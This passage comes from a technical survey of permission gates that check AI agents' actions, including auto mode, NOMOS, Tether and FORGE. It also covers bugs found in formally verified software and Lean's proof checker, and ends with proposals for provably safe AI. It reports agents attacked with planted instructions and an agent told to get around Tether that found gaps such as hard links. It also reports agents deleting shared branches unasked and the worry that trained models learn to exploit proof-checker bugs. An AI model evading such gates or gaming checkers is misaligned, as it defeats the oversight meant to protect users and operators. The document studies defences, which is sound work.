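Other evidence for auto mode is weaker. A grading model reviewed real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a commissioned test with instructions planted in the agent's data, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. Without a gate, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so almost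 all of the resistance comes from the models themselves.

Researchers outside Anthropic have also tested auto mode, using the AmPermBench benchmark. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Compiling a written policy into rules

Many companies already have written rules for staff who handle bookings or payments. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (October 2026) described a compiler that turns these rules into a gate that itself never calls a language model. They tested it on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations that includes policies for an airline and a retailer.

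A compiled rule consists of a condition, the tools it can block and the sentence it came from. Some rules block the tools while the condition holds, and others block them until it holds. For instance, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-changing tool while the booking is in basic economy.

People have to prepare the conditions by hand. For three domains, the researchers wrote 34 of them, such as "the user has confirmed", each with a small program that decides whether it is true. They also recorded which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments it reads. The compiler then makes four passes:

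1. *Parse* splits the policy into clauses.
2. *Extract* asks a language model to propose rules for each clause. The model can use only the prepared conditions and can only say when to block, and it goes through the whole policy five times.
3. *Resolve* checks every proposed rule with ordinary code and repairs or rejects the defective ones. It then drops rules that appeared in only a minority of the five attempts.
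4. *Materialize* writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences and a report of every repair and rejection.

One defect came from the retailer's instruction to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model proposed a rule that blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated, including the two identity-lookup tools needed for authentication, so no conversation could have got past its first step. *Resolve* detected this circular dependency and exempted the two tools.

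Defects of this general kind appeared in 29 of the 79 rules proposed for the airline (37%) and 7 of the 53 proposed for the retailer (13%). Some rules required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight. Others read an argument the tool doesn't have. Most of the remaining proposals were duplicates, which left ten rules for the airline and five for the retailer. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate batch of proposals, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked. A much larger language model made some of the same mistakes.

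These checks establish that a rule can function, but not that it matches the policy. The researchers therefore replay the rules on recorded conversations from an agent without a gate, and count how often each rule would have blocked a call in a conversation that ended well. In a third domain, a phone company, the policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule instead forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The replay exposed the error because the rule blocked 47 of 49 legitimate requests.

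Smaller errors remained. The basic-economy rule also blocks upgrades to a better cabin on the same flights, which the airline's policy allows. The separate rules that the researchers wrote by hand to measure violations contained the same mistake. The researchers found it only when they compared the gate's refusals with another language model's judgement and then rechecked the policy.

### What the compiled gate prevented and what it cost

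While the agent works, the gate collects facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's own statements. Each confirmation covers one attempt, as in the monitor that locks again after every deletion, so if a booking fails because of a formatting error, the agent has to ask the customer again before it retries.

Yu and colleagues counted how many of the agent's changes to the database violated the hand-written rules. The share fell from 66.3% (234 of 353 changes) to 2.6% (3 of 116) for the airline, and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer.

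The agent's violation rate without the gate depends on what counts as confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the rates are 36.8% and 13.6% without the gate and 2.6% and 5.3% with it. The gated airline agent also made only a third as many changes, which partly explains why it violated the policy less. The figures cover only the 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses in the hand-written rules. More than half of the retail agent's remaining violations concerned two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. Operators get no warning of such gaps while the gate is running.

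The gate didn't clearly reduce the number of completed tasks on τ²-bench. The agent completed 47.6% of the airline tasks with the gate and 39.2% without it. On retail tasks, it completed 50.2% with the gate and 52.4% without it. Both differences could be due to chance, though on airline tasks the gated agent was significantly better at succeeding two, three or four times in a row.

Performance on legitimate tasks fell more on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks involving untrusted data. AgentDojo doesn't include policies, so the researchers wrote one page of rules for each of its four settings.

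| Setting | Ordinary tasks completed without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The main rule lets the agent send, share or change things only if the user named the recipient, file or address. Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay, or have paid that person before, which the banking rule also accepts. But if a Slack user asks for a summary of an article a colleague posted, the agent has to open a link that it found in a message. The gate can't distinguish that link from one planted by a stranger. Yu and colleagues conclude that no tuning can solve this problem unless the rule changes.

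Some of the hand-written conditions are also crude. The gate decides whether the user requested a change by looking for words such as "update" or "pay" in the user's messages. It refused one legitimate request to "add an event" because the request contained none of these words. A match also shows only that the user asked for some change, not that they asked for the one the agent is about to make. Auto mode's classifier makes a similar mistake when it takes "clean up the PR" as consent. The compiled gate at least makes this mistake predictably, and anyone can read its rules, although the company behind NOMOS has not released the code that evaluates them.

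### Labels that follow the data

Rules about named tools are of little use when an agent can type arbitrary commands, because a single command may start a script that reads ten files and contacts a server. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities presented Tether, a gate that checks what a command does rather than how it is written (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, *Tether*, 2026). Tether first runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's system calls (requests to the operating system) and translates them into eleven kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. If the policy allows all of these actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files; otherwise it discards them.

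Every file has a confidentiality label, which can be Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in increasing order. A second label shows whether the file's content is trusted. Tether also keeps a label for the agent's context, meaning everything the agent has read so far. The labels change with each action:

*read f: label(context) becomes label(context) ⊔ label(f)*

*copy f to g: label(g) becomes label(f) ⊔ label(folder of g)*

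The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For confidentiality, this is the higher of the two.

Suppose an agent may upload a public status report to an outside website, but must keep the company's list of servers private. Tether allows the agent to upload the report. If the agent later copies the server list into the report and runs the same upload command, Tether refuses, because copying the list made the report Sensitive. A gate that checked each command separately would have to treat both uploads alike.

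System calls don't show what a program does with the data it reads, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This causes some false alarms, but Tether doesn't miss a flow as long as the tracing is complete.

### Proofs for runs of any length

The policy in the experiments has 24 rules, written in a small language inside the proof assistant Lean. A language model helped draft them, and the researchers revised them repeatedly. With that many rules and exceptions, gaps are hard to spot by reading, so the researchers stated seven properties that the whole policy should have, and a language model wrote proofs that Lean checked.

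One property is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if the context contained none at the start. The core of the proof is an induction over the agent's actions. If the context's label is at most Sensitive before an action, it is also at most Sensitive afterwards. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise the label, and the policy forbids both when the data is Secret. An allowed read or receive therefore combines two labels that are at most Sensitive, and the result is at most Sensitive too. By induction, this holds for runs of any length. The full proof also has to show that Secret data can't lose its label before it reaches the context, for example by moving from file to file.

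Other properties are that protected system files stay unchanged apart from listed exceptions, that sensitive data reaches only local machines and the application's own services, and that the agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. Testing could not establish any of these properties because the number of possible runs is unlimited.

The proofs are about abstract actions, and connecting those to a real computer relies on a trusted computing base that includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the temporary file system, the network proxy, Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, and the code that translates system calls into actions. An error in the translation is perhaps the greatest danger. If the code doesn't account for one way of copying a file, the policy will be applied correctly but to a wrong label. Sistla and colleagues tested the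 translation with randomly generated file operations and with an agent told to get around the gate. Early versions had gaps, including one that failed to handle hard links, which give the same file a second name. By the third version the agent no longer succeeded, but this result comes from testing and is not part of the proof.

### Tether's results and its limits

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope. It also interrupted 2.3% of harmless runs on MonitoringBenchHonest (5 of 218) and 5.0% on LinuxArena (69 of 1,372). In 50 of these 74 false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, which some users would want to know about. Another 17 came from reads of confidential files. When an agent searches a whole disk for a word, it opens every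 file on the disk, and Tether treats the agent as having read them all.

Tether can't recognize harm that lies in the meaning of what the agent writes, such as damaging code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Writing that code doesn't send data anywhere it shouldn't go, so rules about files and data flows don't catch it. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena would require a check on what the content means. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve databases or background processes. Tether can detect these and block them or ask the user, but it can't yet follow data through them. A developer whose agent needs a database therefore has to choose between blocking part of its work and giving up some of Tether's guarantee.

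Someone also has to label which files are sensitive and which servers the agent may contact. The researchers did this for each task from its description, without looking at the harmful part. But they refined the shared rules on benchmark runs, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on unfamiliar tasks.

### Three more ways to use explicit rules

FORGE, from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tracks which earlier messages and tool results may have influenced an action. Its rules are in Datalog, a database language in which rules can refer to themselves. An approval rule looks like this:

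*Deny(a) if ProtectedCall(a) and not HasApproval(a)*

A Datalog query over a finite set of facts always finishes, so the gate always reaches a decision. The gate's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the gate and the facts it receives are accurate. A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues give no guarantee for that step and recommend checking the result against the original policy. With FORGE, the share of τ²-bench tasks that agents completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. On AgentDojo, the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

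*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* translates policies into Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon Web Services. One language model drafts the rules. Cedar's tools reject drafts with syntax errors, contradictions or rules that have no effect, and another model compares the draft with the original text. The test case was an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. The resulting gate blocked 94% to 100% of recorded runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, even when the task was ordinary.

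The paper counts this as good coverage of the policy, and it may be, since other researchers had coded only 23 of the 88 rules by hand. But a gate that refused every write would have scored 100%. The paper didn't measure whether an agent could still do its job, and it warns that developers switch off protections that are too strict. Cedar also evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. To enforce the deletion rule, other software would have to store the user's confirmation and supply it with each request.

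*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) deals with changes to a gate's permissions. It gives an example in which widening a permission blocks legitimate work and allows an unintended action. An agent may delete files A and B once each. The gate checks its permissions in order and uses the first that fits. The first permission covers B and the second covers A. A developer then widens the first to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A, it uses up the first permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can no longer delete B but can delete A a second time.

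To rule out broken workflows, Agenra searches for a relation between the old and new counters of used permissions. Whenever the old permissions could cover a call, the new ones must cover it too, and the relation must still hold after the call. By induction, every sequence of calls that worked before the change also works after it. In a test on 51 changes written by the researchers, Agenra approved all 21 that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that didn't.

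This approval does not establish safety. For example, raising an agent's email limit from one to two breaks no workflow but allows a second email. Lean proofs cover the compiled core that checks calls while the agent works, but the Python code that translates the policy and passes on the calls has no proof. The application's developer still has to write the rules.

### Weighing trained and explicit gates

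The error rates in this section measure different things. Auto mode's 0.4% is a share of calls, while Tether's 2.3% is a share of runs. At 0.4% per call, 33% of 100-call runs would have at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Results on the same benchmark can also differ for reasons unrelated to the gate. Without a gate, the small open model in the NOMOS experiments completed 39.2% of the airline tasks, while the larger models in the FORGE experiments completed 74.7%.

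Sistla and colleagues ran a trained gate and an explicit gate on the same recordings. They used an open-source version of auto mode with Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its prompt.

| Gate | Harmful runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs interrupted | Harmful runs blocked, LinuxArena | Harmless runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
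| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

The comparison favours Tether, because its developers included only runs that it can model and had tuned its policy on these benchmarks. Interruptions in auto mode also disrupt users less than the table suggests, because the classifier's refusal goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way or asks the user for permission. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Still, in the test auto mode couldn't detect harm inside scripts whose behaviour isn't visible in the command, and it applied Tether's list of permitted servers inconsistently even with the list in its prompt.

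Explicit gates are better for requirements of this kind, where the developer can name the permitted servers or the protected files. A gate always gives the same verdict on the same facts, and when it makes a mistake, someone can find the cause and fix it for good. Rewording a classifier's prompt doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts or a lasting fix.

A trained gate is better in situations nobody has foreseen. One user of Claude Code asked it to "clean up old branches", and the agent set about deleting branches on the shared server. Someone making that request may mean only the copies on their own computer, and a list of permitted commands can't determine which they mean. An explicit gate could require confirmation before every deletion, but the experiment with the testers shows that this may offer little protection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a phone app has a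 fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, while an agent's purpose depends on what the user types next. According to the paper, verifying that a policy captures what people intended is an open problem.

Developers can combine fixed rules with a classifier. Claude Code applies its fixed rules first. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", categories of action that the classifier is designed never to approve, whatever the user says. These are stricter than ordinary block rules but don't amount to a proof, because a language model still decides whether an action belongs to the category. Sistla and colleagues suggest using a classifier to label the actions that Tether can't interpret. The guarantee would then depend on the classifier, as it does when a monitor's formula contains a learned predicate.

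### Whether any of these gates is synthesized

No algorithm derived any of these gates from a formal specification in the way the game-solving tools derived the bus arbiter, so none of them counts as synthesized in the strict sense. The closest is generate and check, which Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, apply to policies. A language model drafts the rules, and the solver Z3 then looks for a situation *r* and a decision *v* such that

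*the policy gives decision v in situation r, and v violates a security requirement*

If Z3 finds a counterexample, the model revises the policy. If Z3 proves that none exists, administrators review the policy and deploy it. The search can cover every case because a situation consists of a fixed list of facts with finitely many values. But a language model supplies some of those facts while the agent works, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Z3's proof doesn't cover errors in the facts supplied this way.

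| System | Origin of the rules | What a formal check or proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Prompt and user settings | Nothing |
| NOMOS | Compiled from a written policy by a language model and fixed checks | Each rule can function |
| Cedar translation | Compiled from instructions by a language model | Syntax, contradictions and rules without effect |
| FORGE | Written by hand or translated by a language model | Optional checks for contradictions and redundant rules |
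| Agenra | Written by hand | The core that enforces the rules, and the effect of changes on workflows |
| Tether | Drafted with a language model and revised | Seven properties of the whole policy |
| ActGov | Drafted by a language model | Stated security requirements |

Synthesis algorithms add little for many permission rules. For example, an engineer can write the gate for *always (delete → confirmed)* directly from the formula.

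Synthesis becomes useful when rules interact. NOMOS checks one rule at a time, and Yu and colleagues constructed two rules that pass every check although each blocks a tool that the other requires. If an agent may open an order only after verifying the customer's card, and may verify the card only after opening the order, it can never handle an order. The algorithm for the Dutch locks would find this conflict if an engineer marked "order handled" as a state that must stay reachable.

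That algorithm needs a model of what each tool does. NOMOS already has part of this model because it records which tools can satisfy which conditions. Across all three domains, its 34 true-or-false conditions have at most about 17 billion combinations for a single order or booking. Synthesis for Lock III took a few seconds with a far larger model.

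## Bugs found in formally verified software

The gaps that testing found in Tether were outside the part its proofs cover, as were most bugs researchers have found in other software with machine-checked proofs. People or AI agents wrote all of this software and proved it correct, without using a synthesis algorithm. The results therefore show how well a proof protects against bugs, regardless of how the design was produced.

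### Three distributed systems

A distributed system can keep copies of the same data on several servers, so the data survives if one crashes. The servers follow a protocol to keep their copies consistent, and such protocols are hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three formally verified research prototypes: IronFleet, which uses Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, which use the proof assistant Coq.

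"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs found in three systems over more than eight months. The researchers read the code and documentation to find out what each proof assumed, then tried to make those assumptions fail. One of their tools duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned spurious system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

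| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Layer connecting the proved code to network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |

Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang. Chapar's algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or repeat packets, so a repeated packet could overwrite new data with old. One of Verdi's crashes even happened in code generated from the verified part, whose proof didn't cover memory use. A function called itself once for every entry that a lagging server had missed, and it ran out of memory after about 500,000 entries.

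The specification bug in IronFleet did no damage because the servers ignored repeated requests. But when the researchers disabled that behavior by changing seven lines, the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included this protection. The build tool's bug was worse because, while it was active, the tool accepted any program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

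None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, although the researchers had looked specifically for such bugs. Of 555 sampled bugs that users and developers reported over one year in four unverified systems, 12 were protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the proofs seem to have removed the kind of error they addressed. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its connecting layer either.

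### Random programs for C compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) made a fairer comparison in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* by running the same test on verified and unverified software. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug.

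"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs in eleven compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

One of the eleven was CompCert, which has a proof that the compiled program behaves like the original. Csmith found six bugs in CompCert's front end that produced wrong code. The front end interprets the C source and had no proof at the time. In one case the compiler compared two numbers as if neither could be negative, so it read −1 as a very large positive number. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The next tool in the chain rejected the faulty instructions, so they never ran.

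The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's middle part, which optimizes the program, although they found some there in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. After that, Csmith ran for about six years of processor time without finding a case where CompCert produced wrong code, though it found such cases in every other compiler tested. Csmith doesn't generate floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so it could have missed bugs in how CompCert handles those.

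### The seL4 kernel and an unmanned helicopter

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. Its developers proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of C behave exactly as specified. For some processors, they also proved that the compiled machine code does, and that no program can read or change another's data without permission.

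seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the project didn't prove. For ARM processors, this includes about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines that start the system. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as modelled and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof about reading data leaves out timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes.

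The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the developers finished the first proof in 2009. Over the same period, the project found small defects in its assumptions about hardware and compilers and in the unverified start-up code. This record comes from the project itself, but outsiders could have contradicted it because the code and proofs are public.

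The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 against attackers in its HACMS programme. In 2013 professional attackers took over the Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer on seL4. They divided the software into partitions that could communicate only through a few permitted channels, and left the camera's old Linux software in its own partition.

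According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the attackers had six weeks with the new version and failed to break in. DARPA then gave them access to the camera partition, but they could not get out of it or disrupt anything outside it, either on the ground or during a flight with test pilots on board. Klein, Andronick and colleagues add in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the attackers had all the code and documentation and full control of the camera's software.

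This is stronger evidence than a random test, because attackers look for the weakest point. DARPA describes the attackers' confinement as a mathematical guarantee. Klein and colleagues, who worked on the system, are more careful. Much of the software, including the network code, had no proof, and the argument that isolated partitions make the whole aircraft secure was informal. The approach also works only for requirements that partitioning can enforce. An attacker who controls the camera can still send false data to the mission software, so that software has to check what it receives.

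A permission gate for an AI agent needs the same isolation. If the agent can write to the gate's memory, it can record a confirmation that the user never gave, and a proof about the gate's rule won't prevent that.

### What people and AI tools found in 2026

AI agents have made this kind of search much easier. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes giving a Claude agent the code of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. The author first removed the theorems so that the agent wouldn't give up on finding bugs because it knew the code was verified.

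In about 19 hours, the agent ran the library on 105 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. It also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. The reader tried to reserve as much memory as a file's header specified, without checking the size first.

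A dispute over the cryptographic library libcrux shows how a specification can be wrong while the code is right. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused messages in the Signal app to fail to decrypt. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, describes three of those four in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026).

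One bug was a rounding error in the specification. A program can round a division to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder. The specification divided by a power of two but added 1664, which is half of a different divisor, so at one setting it turned 0 into 832. The running code used the correct formula, so an attempt to prove that it met the specification should have failed. But the build settings made the checker accept that module without checking it. Another faulty statement, that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit, was also accepted because the build skipped slow proofs by default.

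Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, had written on the developers' behalf that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. This is still true in a narrow sense, since none of the three errors was in the running code. But the project's documentation listed the modules as proved when the checker had never examined those proofs. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the developers, but anyone can redo the arithmetic. Bhargavan also reports that the specifications of an older library, HACL*, were found to be wrong twice in nine years, and that bugs in unverified code were more common.

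### Bugs in the proof checker

Lean's kernel, which checks every proof, had serious bugs too. In July 2026 its developers fixed two that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of "false", from which any statement follows.

Patrick Hulin found the first of two bugs in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It didn't affect users who checked suspicious proofs with the recommended tool, comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The second did affect them, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Ramana Kumar had used it in an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers. The developers had a fix an hour after they received a report, according to an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have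 this bug, but it had another, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug outside Lean's kernel. Lean's compiled code for one text operation gave a different result from the operation's logical definition, and this contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug can be exploited only in a proof that relies on the compiler. Lean lists an extra axiom for any such proof, so a user who checks the list can reject it.

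An honest mathematician is unlikely to find such a bug by accident. In generate and check, however, a trained model writes the proofs, and its training may have rewarded whatever the checker accepted. One of the two bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* expects models trained on Lean proofs to learn to exploit Lean's bugs, because reinforcement learning so often produces models that cheat. He adds that this may already have happened, since it is unclear whether OpenAI was looking for all the Lean bugs it reported. Checking each proof with two independent checkers makes cheating harder, but Kumar's example shows that it is still possible.

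### Which failures trained components share

The failures in this section have five origins, and trained components share four of them.

| Origin | Example in verified software | Counterpart in a trained component |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | Rounding formula in libcrux | Wrong labels or a badly chosen reward |
| False environment assumption | Chapar's reliable network | Real inputs that differ from the training data |
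| Flawed checker | Bugs in Lean's kernel | No close counterpart |
| Unverified neighbour | CompCert's front end, lean-zip's archive reader | Bugs in the code that supplies inputs or carries out decisions |
| Hardware | Defects in seL4's hardware assumptions | The same |

A faulty chip or a bug in neighbouring code can make a component fail, whether it was synthesized or trained. This section has little evidence about hardware because Fonseca and colleagues left it out of their search and the seL4 project doesn't describe its defects.

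False assumptions affect both verified and trained components, but a proof makes them easier to find. Chapar's proof depended on a stated assumption about the network, which a tester could try to violate. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for such assumptions that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. A trained component depends on the assumption that future inputs will resemble past ones, which nobody can break down into a list of conditions to test.

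Flawed proof checkers and proofs that nobody ran, as in libcrux, are problems specific to formal verification. A faulty test script can also misstate a classifier's error rate, but a single contradiction in a proof checker is enough to make it accept any design. Trained components, in contrast, make mistakes on ordinary inputs even when the hardware, neighbouring code and training labels are all correct. Claude Code's classifier did this when it treated "clean up the PR" as consent. The searches described above found hardly any errors of this kind in proved code.

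Wrong specifications are the greater danger for synthesis. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy, since a verified component violates its intended requirement only if the code has an error and the specification or the checker has a matching one. In libcrux, people had written the code separately from the specification, so the specification's wrong formula did not reach the product. Synthesizing the code from that specification would have built the wrong formula into it, and the proof would have been valid.

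The designer of a synthesized component therefore needs another source of redundancy. One is testing by people who didn't write the specification, which is how the missing rule for the Algera lock gates was exposed. Another is to introduce an error into a correct design and see whether the checker rejects it, as Fonseca and colleagues tried on IronFleet. If a deletion gate still passes after someone alters it to allow ten deletions per confirmation, the specification doesn't limit a confirmation to one deletion.

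## The proposals for provably safe AI

Most components proved correct so far are small, such as an arbiter, a gate or a kernel. Some researchers want to use proofs to make AI as a whole safe. One proposal would replace trained networks with verified programs, and another would keep the networks and check their outputs. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme around the second idea, but has since redirected it to verified software.

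### Software and chips that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that only mathematical proof can control an AI more intelligent than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification, and the computer runs the program only if the proof is correct. A hostile AI may write both the code and the proof, but it must not write the proof checker. The Airlock applies the same idea to an agent's tool calls.

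Hardware would enforce the rule. Without a proof, a graphics processor would not run a program, a DNA synthesizer would not make a sequence, and a drone would not take off. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist group plans to design a virus with AI, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past all of them.

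Some specifications for these machines are far harder to write than others. "Nobody gets in without valid credentials" is easy to formalize, and Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with requirements like that, but nobody has a formal definition of "this DNA is safe for humans". Proofs are less of an obstacle than they were in 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that AI could not yet write them at the necessary scale. The vericoding results show that reasoning models can now write proofs for many small programs.

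The paper also gives a mathematical reason for demanding proof. Gödel's completeness theorem states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that a safety property without a proof can be violated somehow, and that a sufficiently capable AI may find out how. This conclusion is too strong, because the theorem implies only that a property with no proof is violated in some world that fits the axioms, and that world may not be ours. For example, if the axioms for a lock omit how fast its gates close, no proof about timing exists, even if the real gates always close in time. If the axioms describe a finite machine completely, every true safety property has a proof, but it may be too long for anyone to find.

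They also write that even the most powerful AI can't fake safety by proving a false theorem. The bugs in Lean's kernel show that this is true only if the checker is correct. A small checker is easier to get right, and the paper mentions a 300-line Python checker for MetaMath.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because networks look too messy to verify. In their view, a network's advantage lies in learning, because small changes to its parameters change its output smoothly and an optimizer can improve it step by step. This doesn't work for a Python program. They argue that once training has discovered a good algorithm, ordinary software can run it just as efficiently. ACAS Xu is a reason not to assume this, because its engineers trained networks to replace an ordinary lookup table that was too big for older aircraft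 hardware. Ordinary software can match a network only if someone finds a compact enough program.

A language model could write such a program from what it has learned, or a separate tool could extract the algorithm from the trained network. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that a model able to explain all its own skills would already be as intelligent as a human, and that by then it may be too late.

### Reading a program out of a trained network

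Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built such a tool, called MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as memory:

*hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)*

*yᵢ = g(hᵢ)*

Here *x* is the input, *h* the hidden state and *y* the output, and *f* and *g* are small networks. One task is to add two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at every step. MIPS has four stages:

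1. It trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. It simplifies the network's weights. Many sets of weights compute the same function, and training usually ends with a messy one, so MIPS converts it to a standard form and rounds weights that are almost whole numbers.
3. It records the hidden states on many examples. For binary addition, 10,000 of these states form four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turn out to be the output digit and the carry.
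4. It replaces *f* and *g* with lookup tables over those bits and searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the tables.

If *a* is the output digit, *b* the carry, and *c* and *d* the two input digits, the resulting program computes

*next a = b xor c xor d*

*next b = (b + c + d > 1)*

This is ordinary addition with a carry, which MIPS found without seeing any human code. The researchers then wrote a Dafny proof by hand, showing that the program adds any binary numbers correctly, not just those in the test set.

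When a network stores whole numbers instead of bits, the hidden states lie on a grid, and MIPS has to work out the spacing. If the states are at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when asked to write a program from examples. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, but reasoning models have since improved so much that this comparison is mostly of historical interest. The 62 tasks also exclude any on which training had failed, so the result measures only how often MIPS could extract a program from a network that already worked perfectly.

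MIPS worked only in narrow cases. It extracted addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 through 7, and the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four. The researchers give two main reasons for its failures. Noise in the hidden states can put wrong entries into the lookup tables, and then no simple formula fits. Some networks also store information as a continuous quantity rather than as separate bits or integers, for instance when they track which digit has occurred most often.

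The search also grows quickly. For *b* bits, MIPS tries every way of matching 2^b clusters to 2^b bit patterns, which means 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. The largest hidden state in the experiments had 81 numbers, whereas a language model has billions of parameters.

Even a perfect extraction tool would reproduce the network's mistakes. The proof for the adder was possible because everyone agrees on what addition is. If a tool extracted a readable program from a network that recognizes pedestrians, engineers could inspect the program, but they would still have no specification to prove it against. If they can write the specification and already know a suitable algorithm, as with the deletion gate, they don't need to train a network first. Extraction is most useful when the requirement is clear but nobody knows a good algorithm.

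### World model, specification and verifier

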